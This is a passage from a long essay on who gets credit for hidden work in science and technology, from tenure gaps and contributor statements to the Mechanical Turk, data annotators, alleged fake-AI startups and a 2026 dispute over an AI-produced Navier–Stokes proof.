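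The weakness is in how Kusumegi and colleagues classified people's work. They knew what acknowledged people had done only from the wording of the thanks, which they searched for nouns. They counted someone thanked for "help" under investigation and analysis, along with an author who had designed the method, although the two may have done very different amounts of work.

### Sharing a paper with a man

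A woman can also lose credit as a named author if readers assume that her co-author did the work. Economics is a good field for testing this because its papers usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of names does not show who did most. For *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020) collected the CVs of 613 economists who came up for tenure (a permanent post) at 35 leading American departments between 1985 and 2014. About 73 per cent of the men and 52 per cent of the women received tenure, although both groups had published around eight papers on average.

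Before any adjustment, women were 22 percentage points less likely than men to get tenure. The gap fell to about 13 points after adjustment for factors including journal ranking, citations, field, department and time taken to come up for tenure. Much of the remaining gap came from joint papers. Each additional co-authored paper was associated with a 7.4-point rise in a man's chance of tenure but only a 4.7-point rise in a woman's. Women who wrote all their papers alone did about as well as men. If departments had treated women's papers in the same way as men's, the remaining gap would have shrunk by another 8.5 points.

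The penalty fell on women who wrote with men. A paper written only with men raised a woman's chance by 1.8 percentage points, and one written only with women raised it by about 10, though the second estimate is rough because there were few such papers.

Sarsons and colleagues then tested other explanations. Adjusting for the co-authors' seniority made little difference, so women were not losing credit just because they worked with famous professors. In a survey, women said they presented their joint papers about as often as men did, which counts against the idea that people associated the work with the male co-author because he presented it. Women also expected the same reward from a joint paper as men did, which suggests that strong women were not avoiding joint work because of the penalty. This counts against the idea that the women who wrote with men were weaker researchers who could not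 publish alone.

The team could not tell from the CVs whether the women had done less of the joint work, so it ran two experiments. In one, participants saw two people's quiz scores, either separately or combined, and predicted how each would do on later quizzes. When they saw only the combined score on a stereotypically male topic, they expected the woman to do worse than the man. On stereotypically female topics they expected the two to do equally well, although women tended to do better on them. In the other experiment, people who worked in human resources divided the credit largely according to their beliefs about men's and women's abilities.

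The experiments show that people divide credit unequally when they cannot see who did what, but they don't show that tenure committees did so. One result also fits the theory badly. A man gained nearly as much from a joint paper as from a solo one, so two men who wrote together received more than one paper's worth of credit between them. The team also checked whether women refused tenure after joint work later outperformed the men who had been refused, but the data were too noisy to tell.

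The same analysis of sociologists, who list authors by contribution, found no penalty for women who co-authored. First authorship was associated with a 5 per cent increase in the chance of tenure for both sexes. Listing authors by contribution may have protected the women, but sociology also has more women, and the study could not separate the two effects.

Sarsons submitted the paper alone. After the *Journal of Political Economy* conditionally accepted it, three other economists pointed out that her experiment overlapped with theirs. The two projects merged, and the three economists, two of them men, became her co-authors. Her name comes first, out of alphabetical order.

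### What contributor statements have changed

In the late 1990s, journals began printing statements of who did what, each in its own format, according to *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021). CRediT, introduced in 2015, replaced these formats with a standard list of 14 roles. The roles include conceptualization, software, data curation, supervision and funding acquisition, and one person can have several.

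The clearest change is in how many papers carry a contribution statement. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, report that 22.5 per cent of the 2024 papers with searchable full text, nearly 850,000, used the taxonomy's roles. PLOS requires them, while many other publishers only ask for a sentence at the end of the manuscript. Contribution statements are still uncommon in research on data visualization and on how people use computers, according to *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026).

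The 22.5 per cent figure comes from *The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) at ten*, a survey of the taxonomy's first decade. Its public reviewers pointed out that the figure measures how many papers list roles, not whether the lists are fair. A senior scientist may decide what goes in the list, or a team may fill it in only because the journal requires it.

Researchers have also used contribution statements to compare the roles credited to men and women. *Persistent Hierarchy in Contemporary International Collaboration* (2024) found that men in PLOS papers were less likely than women to be listed for investigation and more likely to be listed for supervision, even after adjusting for how much each person had published. *Gender inequities in patterns of authorship contributions in dentistry* found no significant difference between men and women in any of the roles it tested. Both studies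 cover only people listed as authors.

Hosseini and colleagues stress that CRediT was never meant to decide who becomes an author. Its software role would describe Wu's work for Watterson well, but someone would still have had to list her as an author. Kusumegi and colleagues note that acknowledgements have no comparable standard. All the papers in their sample date from after PLOS adopted CRediT in 2016, and women were still more likely than men to appear in the acknowledgements. The study has no earlier papers for comparison, so the gap may have been wider before.

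Dung and colleagues used CRediT-style roles in their own paper. Two of its nine authors, Edgar Castellanos and Francisca Catalan, are listed only for data curation.

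## Services presented as automatic but run by people

Readers of a 1970s genetics paper could at least learn from the acknowledgements that a programmer had worked on it, but some inventions have depended on hiding the human work from the audience. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, presented a chess-playing machine to the Empress Maria Theresa in Vienna. The machine, known as the Turk, was a life-sized wooden figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. It won most of its games because a strong player was hidden in the cabinet. Kempelen and a later owner, the showman Johann Maelzel, exhibited it in Europe and America into the 1830s.

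### How the chess player worked

Before a game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet to convince the audience that it held only machinery. He always opened the doors in the same order. While he held a candle behind the clockwork on the left, the operator sat on the right. The exhibitor shut the back door, and the operator slid his seat to the left, behind the clockwork, which filled only the front of its compartment. The exhibitor could then open the right-hand side.

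During the game the operator worked by candlelight, and the smoke escaped through the figure's turban. Each chess piece had a magnet in its base, and a small piece of metal hung under every square. When the opponent lifted a piece, the metal below it dropped, and when he put the piece down, the magnet pulled up the metal under the new square. The operator watched these movements and copied the game onto his own small board. Levers linked this board to the figure's left arm, so when he moved a pointer over one of his squares, the wooden hand moved over the same square above him, and turning the pointer closed the fingers.

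Babbage played the Turk in London in 1820 and lost. The following year Robert Willis, later a professor at Cambridge, published *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player*. He worked out from the size of the cabinet and the order in which its doors were opened that a grown man could hide inside. He wrongly thought the operator put his own arm into the figure's sleeve, but he was right that a hidden person was playing.

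Edgar Allan Poe's well-known essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) argued, partly on mistaken grounds, that a person operated the Turk. Poe thought that a machine like Babbage's could calculate, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but that it could not play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. He also thought that a real chess machine would win every game. Chess programs have since refuted both arguments. His stronger evidence was that Maelzel's assistant, William Schlumberger, was never in sight while the Turk was playing, and that when Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, Virginia, the performances stopped until he recovered.

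Schlumberger was one of several expert players who worked inside the cabinet over the years. Another, Jacques Mouret, revealed the secret to a French magazine in 1834. Until then, anyone who lost to these men and believed the machine was automatic credited the chess to Kempelen or Maelzel. Kempelen does deserve credit for the clever engineering of the arm and the sliding seat.

### Mechanical Turk and ImageNet

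In 2005 Amazon launched Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service named after the chess-playing figure. Customers post small tasks that computers do badly, such as deciding whether two product pages describe the same thing, and people around the world do them for a few cents each. Amazon's slogan was "artificial artificial intelligence". A programmer can send out the tasks and collect the answers through code, without dealing with a worker.

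The best-known product of this labour is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began to assemble in 2007. Li first considered paying students to find the pictures, but she estimated this would take 90 years. Her team instead took categories from WordNet, a dictionary database, and downloaded candidate pictures for them from search engines. Mechanical Turk workers saw a set of pictures with a definition, for instance of a Burmese cat, and marked the ones that matched.

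Workers made mistakes, and they disagreed more about whether a picture showed a Burmese cat than about whether it showed a cat. So the team first had at least ten people vote on each of a sample of pictures in every category, and used the results to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. For the remaining pictures, it collected votes only until it reached a fixed level of confidence, which took fewer people for easy categories. Deng, Dong and colleagues described this method in *ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database* (2009) and reported that about 99.7 per cent of the labels they checked were right. The finished collection held about 14 million pictures.

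In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on 1.2 million pictures from the ImageNet dataset. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry in that year's contest. The result made their reputations and helped start the present boom in AI. Their paper mentioned the people who had labelled the pictures in one sentence, which said that human labellers had used Amazon's Mechanical Turk tool.

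Nobody concealed these workers, but the papers and the press credited them only as a number or as part of a tool. John Markoff reported in the New York Times that November that ImageNet was the largest academic user of Mechanical Turk and that a worker sorted about fifty pictures a minute. Li told audiences that nearly 50,000 people in 167 countries had taken part. The photographers who took the 14 million pictures received even less attention.

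### Irani's argument

Lilly Irani, a scholar of technology and labour, argued in *The Cultural Work of Microwork* (2015) that hiding such workers is part of what services like Mechanical Turk sell. Giving orders in code lets programmers think of themselves as builders rather than managers of a large, badly paid workforce. Hiding the workers also appeals to investors, who will pay more for a company that looks like a software firm than a call centre. Irani was not a neutral observer, since she and Six Silberman ran Turkopticon, a website where Mechanical Turk workers rated the people who hired them, but this also gave her long contact with the workers.

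Sarkar (2023), writing as an outside observer in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, gives the same two motives: to seem magical to customers and scalable to investors. A service is scalable if it can grow without its costs growing in proportion. Suppose an app buys things for its users and each purchase takes a contractor five minutes. At 100,000 purchases a day, the company needs more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts. If software made the purchases, the company would need only more computers to grow.

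Workers are sometimes explicitly told to hide. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent more than 120 hours with delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. Field operators in ordinary clothes and face masks drove the robots to their standby positions in the morning, then followed them along their routes with controllers, ready to take over. They had orders to stay out of sight in nearby buildings while customers collected their food. Shop staff loaded the robots and split orders too big for one robot between several. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". Both districts were state-supported test sites, so the robots were also there to display national progress, a motive that Irani's account of start-ups doesn't cover.

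One objection to Irani's argument is that customers rarely see the people behind any product, and few would call a shoe company deceitful for not showing its factory in its shops. Amazon also announced the human labour in the name of its service, so the programmers who used it knew what they were buying. The argument is strongest where a company resells the work as automatic to someone who would have paid less, or nothing, for human labour.

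The credit that hidden workers deserve also depends on what they do. Poe's remark about Schlumberger's illness suggests judging this by asking what would happen if they all stayed at home.

| What the people do | If they all stayed at home tomorrow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task live | The service stops | The chess Turk |
| Correct the machine | The service continues with more mistakes | A reviewer checking a doubtful receipt |
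| Supplied examples earlier | Nothing changes until the machine needs retraining | ImageNet's labellers |

### Live work: the Nate shopping app

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. The company promised that its app would buy anything from any online shop with a single tap, using AI to choose the size, fill in the address and pay. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him. Both accuse him of lying to investors about the AI. He has pleaded not guilty, and the following account consists of allegations.

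According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger about Nate's current failure rate, meaning how often a human had to get involved. He replied in February 2020 that the success rate was 93 to 97 per cent, and above 99 per cent on the sites its target customers used most. The SEC alleges that contractors were then placing virtually all the orders by hand. In June 2021, while Nate was selling about $34 million of shares, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

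Saniger's answer to the investor covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that fairly represented the entire world. Because the investor had asked about "today", Saniger's lawyers would have difficulty arguing that he was estimating what the software could do.

In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says that Nate used hundreds of contractors in the Philippines, whom the company called "purchasing assistants". Prosecutors acknowledge that Saniger bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but allege that it never worked consistently. They also say that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret. The SEC says that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete the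 test purchases, and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that those investors' orders would go through quickly.

In autumn 2021 Nate began to use bots, simple programs that work only on websites someone has prepared them for. Saniger had earlier said, when pitching to investors, that bots crash whenever a shop changes its design.

The three kinds of hidden work are central to the case. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), an alert by the American law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly continued to say after a critical news story in June 2022 that Nate used people only for payment risks, labelling data, training and a few "edge cases". On his account, people corrected the machine and supplied it with examples, whereas the government says they did the shopping.

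Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described the prosecution as the first of its kind heading for trial instead of a settlement. Pretrial motions were due in September, and a status conference was set for 5 November. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026.

If the allegations are true, the contractors deserve the credit for nearly everything the app did before it began using bots in autumn 2021. The complaint and the prosecutors' announcement contain no request that they be recognised. The fraud charges concern only the people who bought shares, and the SEC's case rests on what investors would have wanted to know, including how scalable the technology was. This supports Irani's point about why companies hide workers.

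### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company that started in 2016 as Engineer.ai, offered to build apps with an AI assistant called Natasha. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had exaggerated its AI and that human engineers did most of the work. Builder.ai nevertheless raised more than $450 million, some of it from Microsoft, before it collapsed in May 2025. Within days a post on X claimed that Natasha had really been 700 Indian engineers pretending to be a machine, and news outlets around the world repeated it.

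Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, also repeated the claim that Builder.ai's developers were impersonating a chatbot, but withdrew it after speaking to former employees. They told him that a team inside the company had built a real code generator on top of commercial language models. Builder.ai also used several hundred outsourced developers, but they were building customers' apps, not impersonating a chatbot. The impersonation would have been hard anyway, since nobody can type hundreds of lines of working code in a few seconds. A financial scandal brought the company down. Bloomberg reported that its actual sales for 2024 were about a quarter of the figure it had given its lenders.

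Former employees have their own reputations to protect, so their word doesn't settle how much of Natasha worked. But their account is compatible with the 2019 report, because people can write most of the code for a company that overstates its AI without any of them posing as the AI. People who spread the viral story repeated Poe's mistake of assuming that the machine could not have done the work. The story was also unfair to the developers. Builder.ai had credited Natasha with much of their work in its advertising, and the rumour then portrayed them as impostors.

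### Correction: Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Customers in a shop with Amazon's Just Walk Out system pick up what they want and leave. Cameras and shelf sensors record what each person took, and the receipt arrives later. In April 2024 Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its large US grocery shops, and a figure from the news site The Information spread widely. The site's reporter, quoted by Retail Insight Network, said that in mid-May 2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

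The labour historian's essay *Contesting the Idea of Progress* goes further and states that Amazon admitted its AI "actually consisted of workers in India watching surveillance footage", but Amazon has not admitted this. The company said in its published reply, quoted in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*, that human reviewers are common in any AI system that values accuracy.

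Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave Fortune a fuller answer in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024). He said that some people labelled video to train the software to identify who had taken what, while others checked a small share of shopping trips before the receipt went out, mainly those where the software's result was uncertain. He called the idea that people watched shoppers in real time "beyond ludicrous". He said staff had labelled a significant portion of all transactions for training in the early days of the large shops, but that 700 in 1,000 sounded high to him and was not the rate at which receipts were checked.

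Both accounts could be largely true if most of the 700 reviews The Information reported were for training. But Kumar would not say what share of receipts people checked, so outsiders can't test his account. He also said Amazon was replacing the system in grocery shops because customers on a big shopping trip want to see a running total. An Amazon spokesman later told Fortune that changes to the shops' layout and product range would have required significant retraining of the software. So the software still needed training examples, even though Kumar said Amazon also generated artificial ones.

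The reviewers deserve credit for the system's accuracy, and how much depends on the share of receipts they check. If they check 20 in every 1,000, they are a quality-control department, and few customers would feel misled. If they check 700, it would be fairer to say that people did the job with a machine's help. The answer also depends on whether a review takes two seconds or ten minutes. Another of the essay's examples, an "AI-driven" system for taking drive-through orders at American restaurants, is unclear in the same way. Workers in the Philippines processed more than 70 per cent of the orders, but "processed" could mean that they took the order or that they fixed a wrong one.

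### Examples: how people train language models

Most of a language model's training needs no annotators. The developer has it predict the next word over an enormous quantity of text, which millions of people wrote for other purposes. A model trained only this way can continue a passage but is bad at following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and used their work in three steps:

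1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the model trained on these demonstrations.
2. The model produced several answers to the same request, and the contractors ranked them. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model practised on further requests, and training adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

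The reward model gives each answer a score r. By its estimate, the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a contractor prefers A is about 73 per cent. When a contractor prefers B instead, training raises B's score and lowers A's. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores stand in for the contractors' judgement, and the language model can train on them without anyone judging its output.

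The contractors' examples amounted to much less text than the first stage used, but they had a large effect. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. The paper thanked the contractors by name in its acknowledgements, the section where geneticists of the 1970s had thanked their programmers.

Developers have since replaced some of this work with ratings by other AI models and with tasks a computer can mark, but they still hire people to write examples and judge answers. Most of these people get less recognition than OpenAI's forty. *Contesting the Idea of Progress* cites a Guardian report that Kenyan contractors earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour labelling descriptions of murder, rape and child abuse for OpenAI, and Sarkar notes that some of them suffered lasting mental harm. Their labels trained a filter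 for harmful text, and users see less of the result when the filter works well.

A trained model, like a record-playback tape, keeps a skill after the skilled person has left. The tape could only repeat one machinist's movements, but a language model combines the habits of thousands of people and can produce answers that none of them wrote. This is why it is harder to say what credit is owed for examples than for live work, and why mathematicians now argue over how much of an AI proof comes from the papers the model learned from.

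### Who may claim the work

Companies seldom name annotators, and some clients don't let them take credit for their work. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) did eight months of fieldwork in Bangladesh, including interviews with 34 people who find work through online platforms. Fifteen of them did data annotation, and many also did other jobs, such as design or web development. Rahman and Sultana recorded 14 cases in which clients bought a worker's output and strictly limited how the worker could show or mention it. Clients pressed six people to sign non-disclosure agreements and offered nine extra money to stay anonymous. Eight faced threats of legal action for putting finished tasks in their portfolios.

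The counts are small and come from people recruited through training centres, flyers and friends. They also cover all the participants' jobs, so it's unclear how many cases involved training data for AI and how many involved other work, such as designing a logo. Confidentiality has ordinary justifications, too, since a client may not want competitors to learn what it is building. But platform workers have no employer to write a reference, and new clients judge them by ratings and samples, so those who cannot show earlier work lose part of the benefit of having done it. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, found the same lack of recognition throughout their review of 143 papers on online work from the previous decade.

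Some of the workers also hid who they were or how they worked. One man used a friend's identity and computer in the United States to pass as American, and earned far more. A transcriber uploaded her clients' recordings privately to YouTube, tidied the captions its software produced and sent them off. This cut a job of two or three hours to less than thirty minutes. Her clients presumably credited her with typing that software had done.

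Sarkar thinks annotators are owed much more than they get. He argues that with ordinary software, the programmer gets credit for the tool and the user for what they make with it. AI adds a third contributor, the person who labelled the data, and he argues that calling the result "human–AI collaboration" gives that person's share of the credit to the machine. The founder of Infolks, an Indian labelling company, takes the opposite view in an interview that Sarkar quotes. He says that thousands of labourers built the Burj Khalifa but "the whole credit goes to the engineer who designed it", and that the labourers were satisfied with their pay.

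Sarkar replies that labelling is not like carrying bricks, because each set of labels is made for a particular system and requires judgement. This is convincing for the radiologists and farmers he mentions, who label data in their own fields, and for the contractors who wrote OpenAI's demonstrations, but less so for a worker sorting fifty pictures a minute, whose vote mattered only together with several others. Sarkar accepts that some systems, such as those that learn a game by playing against themselves, need no labelled examples. He also asks whether the building labourers got a fair share of the credit in the first place, which the founder's comparison assumes.

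A paper cannot sensibly list 50,000 names, and a list that long would tell readers little about any of them. A company could still publish how many people trained its system, where they worked and what they did, much as Li did for ImageNet. Letting annotators say that they had worked on it would be even easier.

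## Credit for AI mathematics and the Navier–Stokes dispute of 2026

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–96). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps a list of these problems online, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that Bloom had missed. Weil deleted his post, as did Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar announcement. But Bubeck pointed out that searching the literature is hard.

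For a day or two, a machine was credited with solutions that mathematicians had published years earlier. Bloom could correct this quickly because the papers were in print under their authors' names. The search also helped those authors, since their solutions could now be added to the list.

AI systems were soon solving previously unsolved problems. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that AI was changing how people do mathematics even by solving easy problems. By September, according to Smithsonian Magazine, an OpenAI model had solved an Erdős problem from 1946. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had used one of its models to get a result on the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

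That month OpenAI announced a solution to a much bigger problem. This time nobody could point to an old paper that contained the answer, and the dispute was about where the ideas in the new proof had come from.

### What OpenAI's system proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. They apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, at every point of the fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

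Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid cannot be compressed.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, or "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which has four versions, and proving any one of them wins the prize. Proving version A or B means showing that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in endless space (A) or in a box that repeats in every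 direction (B). Proving version C or D means showing that some flow under a smooth force breaks down, in endless space (C) or in the repeating box (D).

OpenAI's system proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

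Allowing a force makes part of this easy, because a mathematician can write down any flow that blows up, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over the force. But the force usually becomes infinite too. A toy equation for a single number, du/dt = u² + f, shows how this can be avoided. The function u = 2/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. Its rate of change is 2/(1 − t)² and its square is 4/(1 − t)², so f has to be −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite at t = 1. But if u = 1/(1 − t), both terms equal 1/(1 − t)². At t = 0.99 each of them is 10,000, yet they cancel and f is zero. OpenAI's vortex needed the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms to cancel in a similar way at every point in space, leaving only a smooth force.

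Real fluids are made of molecules and never reach infinite speed, so the result has no immediate practical use. It shows that the equations can fail to describe a fluid.

### The forcing method

The strategy of using a force came from Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It was unusual, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Since 2013 most people in the field had simulated a promising flow on a computer and then proved that the simulation's errors could not change the outcome, but Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers in his 2021 dissertation. By 2023 he and Córdoba had proved a blow-up in a version of the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity) under a badly behaved force.

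The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) outlines their method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, fine-grained correction that makes the flow more violent near the moment of blow-up but needs very little extra force. It then adds infinitely many more corrections, each smooth and finer than the last, and the infinite sum blows up.

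The sum of the forces can be rough even though each one is smooth. Suppose the extra force in layer k is a wave of height 4⁻ᵏ and frequency 2ᵏ. The heights add up to a finite total. Taking a derivative multiplies the size of a wave by its frequency, so the first derivatives have size 2⁻ᵏ and also have a finite sum. The second derivatives have size 1 in every layer, so their sum does not converge. If the heights shrank much faster, for example as 2 to the power −k², the derivatives of every order would have finite sums and the total force would be smooth. These numbers are only an illustration, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could not get past this obstacle. They had the blow-up, but the prize problem required a smooth force.

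Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, took up their programme with extensive help from Anthropic's Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. After most of a year of slow progress, they got smooth forces for three simpler systems, including the Euler equations. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two spent weeks rewriting it. Buckmaster said that the basic ideas belonged to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics.

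In their paper on the simplest of the three systems, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu say they aim to extend a result by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. *Quanta*, Axios and *Scientific American* do not mention Matei Coiculescu in their reports of the dispute, and all three describe the work as a collaboration between two people.

### The rumour and the 88 hours

OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 1 September, by its own account, it heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones. It set up groups of agents, copies of the model that worked on their own and messaged one another. It gave some groups versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others versions C and D.

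| Date (2026) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Breakthrough on smooth forces | |
| 22 August | Lean check of the forced Euler proof done | |
| 28 August | | Training of the new model begins |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumour and launches the agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician to explain that the work is a personal collaboration | |
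| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster and Bubeck talk | Lean check done; contacts the pair |
| 7 September | They release three results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Announces its proof about 12 hours later |

Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and produced a blow-up with no outside force, a result Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

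The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments a model produces. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that the whole effort, which used 300 billion tokens, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would have cost about $6.5 million. Quanta Magazine reports that Bubeck himself estimated several million.

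### What Lean settles, and the volunteers behind it

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, which a small program checks one logical step at a time. Mathematicians accept that OpenAI's proof is correct because it passed this check. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one mathematicians want proved. If somebody left out the condition that the force must be smooth, for example, Lean would accept a proof of a much easier theorem.

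Lean does not check where a proof came from, so it could not help resolve the dispute that followed. A proof copied line by line from someone else's private drafts would pass as easily as an independent one.

Lean proofs also depend on people whom announcements rarely mention. On its own, Lean has only basic rules of logic. The definitions of a derivative, an integral or three-dimensional space come from Mathlib, a free library that several hundred people, mostly volunteers, have built since 2017. They write the definitions and theorems and review one another's work before adding it. Anyone stating a theorem about fluids in Lean would normally begin with Mathlib.

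In some ways Mathlib gives credit more carefully than a scientific journal. Each file starts with the names of its main authors, such as Jeremy Avigad, Sébastien Gouëzel and Yury Kudryashov for the basic file on derivatives, and the edit history records who changed which line. A Lean proof has to list the files it imports, so a reader can follow a definition back to the people who wrote it. (The ideas in an ordinary proof have no such trail, except for whatever the author chooses to cite.)

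Hardly anyone outside the field reads file headers, though. In its main text, OpenAI attributes the Lean version to GPT-6 Astra and does not mention Mathlib. It acknowledges only "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers."

The volunteers probably also helped train the model, a contribution that would not appear in any list of imports. Mathlib is the largest public collection of Lean proofs, and a model that can translate a long argument into Lean in 17 hours almost certainly learned much of that skill from it. The model would keep working if the volunteers all stopped contributing, just as models trained on ImageNet would keep working without the people who labelled its photographs.

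### The conversations of 6 September

After OpenAI had finished its proof, Bubeck texted Alpöge that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input", and that "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan". OpenAI later wrote that the rumour had led it to believe the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too. They had not, but they thought they had a proof, still unverified, of a somewhat easier version.

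What happened next is disputed. Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck made him two offers. In one, the pair would announce their Euler result before OpenAI published Navier–Stokes. In the other, Buckmaster would write up OpenAI's proof himself, without Alpöge, and acknowledge the model. He says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. He declined both offers. He also alleges that when he said he would make the conversations public, Bubeck answered, "Why would you ruin your career?"

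TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to take anything away from Alpöge. He says he never asked for Alpöge's name to come off Alpöge's own work. They were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he said that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". Bubeck says he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic because Alpöge and Buckmaster had admitted using internal Anthropic models. Buckmaster describes the collaboration as purely personal. Bubeck says that the call turned hostile and that he asked why anyone would risk their career over unfounded accusations. He apologised for the wording. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck and everyone else had acted with integrity.

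The accounts are closer than the headlines suggested. Both men agree that Alpöge's employer came up as an obstacle, and the paper in question seems to have been one about OpenAI's proof, which is also how Willison understood Buckmaster's statement. On that reading, OpenAI was deciding who could be an author of its own proof, on which neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had worked, rather than trying to erase Alpöge from the Euler result. Bubeck's apology confirms that he said something like the reported remark about Buckmaster's career, but nobody outside the conversation has established whether he meant it as a threat.

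OpenAI's offer of authorship was strange because it gave two outsiders credit for something its own system had produced. In most disputes over credit, an institution keeps credit that belongs to somebody with less standing. Courtesy towards people it believed had proved the result first might explain OpenAI's original message, but not why Buckmaster should be lead author after OpenAI learned that the two had proved something else.

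### Did the pair's drafts reach the model?

Buckmaster also raised the more serious possibility that the model had trained on his and Alpöge's Codex sessions. They had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, so the drafts had passed through OpenAI's servers. He says he asked whether the model had trained on the sessions and did not get an answer.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Madison Mills (2026) notes in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts can opt out. OpenAI's Noam Brown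 said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run without live web access.

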